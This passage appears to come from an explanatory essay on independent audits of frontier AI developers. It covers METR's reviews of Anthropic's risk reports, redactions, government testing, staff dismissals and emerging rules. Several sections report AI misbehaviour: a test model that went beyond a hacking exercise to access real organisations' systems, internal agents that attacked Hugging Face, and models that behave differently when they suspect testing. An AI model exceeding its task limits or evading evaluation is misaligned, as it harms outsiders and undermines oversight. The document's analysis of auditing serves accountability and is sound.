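| The released product | How the model behaves for ordinary users | What it would do without its safeguards |
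| An unreleased version, sometimes without safeguards | Some of what the model can do before the public can use it | Whether it can do more; how the company uses it |
| The full internal risk report | Whether the company's conclusion follows from its evidence | Whether the evidence is accurate and complete |
| Internal records and interviews with staff | Whether the report agrees with other evidence | Anything the company declines to provide |
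| Continuing access to internal systems | Some problems that the company missed or did not mention | Whether the company is deliberately hiding something |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. AVERI, an organisation that promotes audits of AI companies, led the work. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on one system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including its security, safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

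Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the best that current practice achieves and recommend it for all frontier developers. They want the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon, which would require more access to non-public information. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

Today's audits offer limited protection against a developer that sets out to cheat. Greenway and NextGen allegedly passed certification by showing the tester different software from what their customers used, and an auditor who relies on a developer's own files could miss a similar substitution.

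Under the proposal, auditors would also disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer, and work on standard terms so that companies could not shop for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent research into alternatives to having companies pay for their own audits. Some co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they may benefit if the idea succeeds. They nevertheless rate the current state of their field rather low.

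### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

One recent outside check is public in enough detail for readers to compare the developer's claim with the outsider's conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of 15 July.

Anthropic supported this rating by arguing that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that the faults it knew about were unlikely to cause great harm. It thought it very unlikely that a model had severe, hidden misalignment throughout its behaviour. If a model did, the company thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also listed ways the argument could be wrong, such as a sudden change in abilities as developers train larger models. It included Claude's review of the assessment, which was not independent because Claude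 is Anthropic's own model.

METR published its review of this part of the report on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made small changes in response to the company's comments but did not alter its conclusions.

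METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

If training had made the July models trustworthy, the same training might work on a more capable successor. But if they were safe mainly because of what they could not do, the July rating is less reassuring for each more capable model, such as the one Anthropic released in November.

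The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these gave METR its low opinion of the company's monitoring. Anthropic may have had a good security reason to withhold them, but the omission made its case look stronger than it was. Outsiders learned this only because METR had read both versions, and they still can't judge how large the weakness is.

Anthropic's veto could have affected the review even though the company did not use it. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism before anyone asks. METR's published wording is harsh enough to suggest that it did not soften much, but readers cannot know what a reviewer with guaranteed access would have written.

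### Earlier reviews

METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in May, when it published its review of Anthropic's February report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR agreed, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed had it relied only on the report. Anthropic had based much of its argument on a survey of its own staff, and METR thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to provide much evidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

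METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field. In a separate review of a sabotage report on the same model, METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low, based partly on its own reasoning. For that review, Anthropic shared five passages it had removed from the public version of the report.

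Anthropic has sometimes provided more than documents. For a pilot review of Anthropic's first sabotage report, METR (2025) received the redacted and unredacted drafts, sent follow-up questions, and got further evidence in writing and in conversation.

METR's repeated agreement with Anthropic's conclusions could mean that Anthropic judges its risks well, even when it documents them badly. It could also mean that a reviewer with partial access rarely finds enough evidence to reject a company's conclusion. The reviews so far can't show which explanation is right, because no catastrophe has tested either side's estimate. They do show that the written argument was weaker than the conclusion implied.

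### More access, more redactions

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, similar to an employee's, and compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing supervisors inside banks. On 15 October the company announced that six METR staff had begun to receive this access. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that they have company hardware and a place to work, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish.

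Anthropic can remove confidential facts from METR's publications. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but often could not describe the missing evidence.

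The assessment still corrected an impression the public report had given. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. The company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

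The public statement was arguably accurate, but it presented an uncertain estimate near the threshold as clearly on one side of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's own estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is also uncertain. According to Brinsa, it applies to well-specified tasks, and a rate of 1.3 times would not have surprised the team. Estimates based on benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumptions. METR worked from records and interviews between August and late October, and did not use the unreleased models directly or ask to. It wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be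 ideal".

Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued against this kind of reliance a few weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that evaluators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. Other scientists could then reach their own conclusions and see which evaluators were competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

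Cotra gives METR's investigation of an OpenAI incident as an example. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). METR published its report in August. Cotra thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can, although METR did not publish its prompts or code.

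Companies do not always insist on heavy redactions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in February and March 2026 on the risk that AI agents inside a developer might operate outside its control. METR, the evaluator, stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

The closer arrangement at Anthropic has also drawn criticism of METR itself. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few staff for the job, and points out that Anthropic can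 take away any authority it has granted.

Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, who acts under a law that the bank cannot cancel. METR cannot stop a release or demand a document. The influence of social ties is harder to judge. METR has published conclusions that embarrass Anthropic, which counts against the idea that it simply protects the company, but they cannot show whether friendships led METR to avoid other questions.

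### Government tests and their accidents

Government testers do not depend on developers for income, but they may still need developers to provide unreleased models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-known example. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* described tests in December 2026 of a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic had not yet released.

One of AISI's tests of an earlier model had already uncovered serious misbehaviour. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The filters that block hacking requests in Anthropic's general releases were off so that testers could see what the model could do. The model also had internet access, which AISI then allowed as standard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in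 nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

AISI published an account of the incident on 4 August, and in October AISI and Anthropic released separate investigations on the same day, so the public can compare the two. Government ownership did not prevent the test from harming outsiders who had not agreed to take part, and AISI no longer provides internet access by default. But AISI had no product to protect when it decided whether to disclose the accident.

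Anthropic has described four other incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the connection was live.

Anthropic's first search for such cases covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a group of tests with internet access. Those tests included the fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). METR's review was useful here even though Anthropic's own staff found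 the gap, because they found it while preparing evidence for METR.

Companies can also overlook faults for a long time when no outsider points them out. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that one of its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months.

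More records cannot solve the problem that models often suspect they are being tested, which weakens outside tests as much as a developer's own.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators often need a developer's staff to explain its records, so they depend on those people feeling free to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts.

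OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke company policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A company that shares secrets with evaluators does need rules about who may share what, and they have to apply to safety staff too.

The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

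The public reports do not show what information the researchers shared or whether they had permission, so an outsider cannot tell which account is right. But the dismissals could make checks harder even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who aren't sure what they are allowed to share may answer an evaluator's questions in less detail or pass them to the legal department, so evaluators would learn less and might not realise it.

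### What the new rules require

Most checks so far have happened because a developer agreed to them. Several governments now want outside checks to be routine, though they differ on how much pressure to apply.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to let qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models. They can skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. The second exception is understandable in a young field, but it means developers can avoid the check when evaluators are scarce. Developers also choose their own evaluators,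 as factories did in Gujarat.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, a law that requires yearly audits of large developers. The first audits, in 2028, will come too late for the models on sale today. Audits could also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so one yearly audit might have to cover several models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that those conclusions expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold.

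An earlier deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are complete, and could pick firms without knowing whether they have the skills the standards will require.

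A commitment to hire an auditor also leaves the most important terms to the contract, such as whether the auditor can see unreleased models or publish an unfavourable result. The public may find it hard to judge the government's own tests too. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models' abilities but decided not to release it, according to Hiscott and colleagues.

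Congress could replace these arrangements with a national law. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

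In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the draft stronger than that bill in some respects and weaker in others. He was not convinced that passing the draft would be better than passing nothing, because it would displace so much state law. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected to the "enormously high bar" for blocking a model. Amodei replied that the company could have handled the matter better, but defended its overall record, including its support for California's SB 53. Anthropic also said it would rewrite the wording on state law, which it called "not precise enough."

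Without licensing, a developer could more easily hire an evaluator that was unqualified or too friendly. But Gujarat's auditors needed certification, and 29% of their audits were still false. A licence is more useful if someone re-checks a sample of the evaluator's work and can withdraw the licence when the results don't match. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to do this for AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of US public companies. Licensing could slow the growth of a field that already has too few people.

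### The case against outside checks

That shortage is the most immediate practical objection. An auditor of a frontier developer needs to understand how it trains, tests and secures its models, and developers want to hire the same experts. METR has six people with close access to Anthropic, and five other companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December. Good tests are also scarce, as METR found when it ran out of tasks hard enough for Mythos 5.

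If demand for audits grows faster than the number of competent auditors, companies may hire firms that can only complete a checklist. Legislators could limit this by starting with the few most advanced developers, as Illinois does by applying its requirement only to large ones. Delaying all audits until there are enough experts would be a poor solution, because people have little reason to train as auditors if nobody is hiring them.

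Developers also worry about leaks, and two recent incidents at METR show why. In March 2026, attackers stole a digital key and used it to run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

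An evaluator that works with several developers may hold secrets from all of them, which makes it a more attractive target than its size suggests. It can reduce this risk by keeping those secrets on each developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some of the auditors, on site and under strict confidentiality agreements. METR's staff at Anthropic already work on company hardware, so less data should leave the building. Financial auditors and security testers routinely handle confidential information under similar terms.

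Cost is a weaker objection to audits for the largest companies. In Gujarat, the fee for proper pollution measurements was nearly twice what factories had been paying. An AI audit is far more expensive than a pollution test, and it also takes up the time of the developer's researchers. But Calvin puts Anthropic's deals for computing power at $500 billion, and no plausible audit would cost a noticeable fraction of that. An audit would be a much greater burden for a small developer with one model and a few dozen staff.

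The possibility of false assurance is harder to answer. A bad audit can be worse than none if it makes regulators or customers stop checking. Gujarat's old audit system produced many reports that appeared to show clean factories, and the regulator trusted them so little that it barely read them. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors could lead people to overestimate what METR can do, even if METR describes its own limits accurately.

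Evaluators can reduce this danger by publishing the terms they worked under. METR reports what it saw, whether the company could veto its text, and whether redactions affected its conclusions. Readers of the October review can therefore see that METR relied on one internal document and thought its evidence inadequate. A company could still try to reassure its customers by quoting only the sentence where METR agreed that the risk was low.
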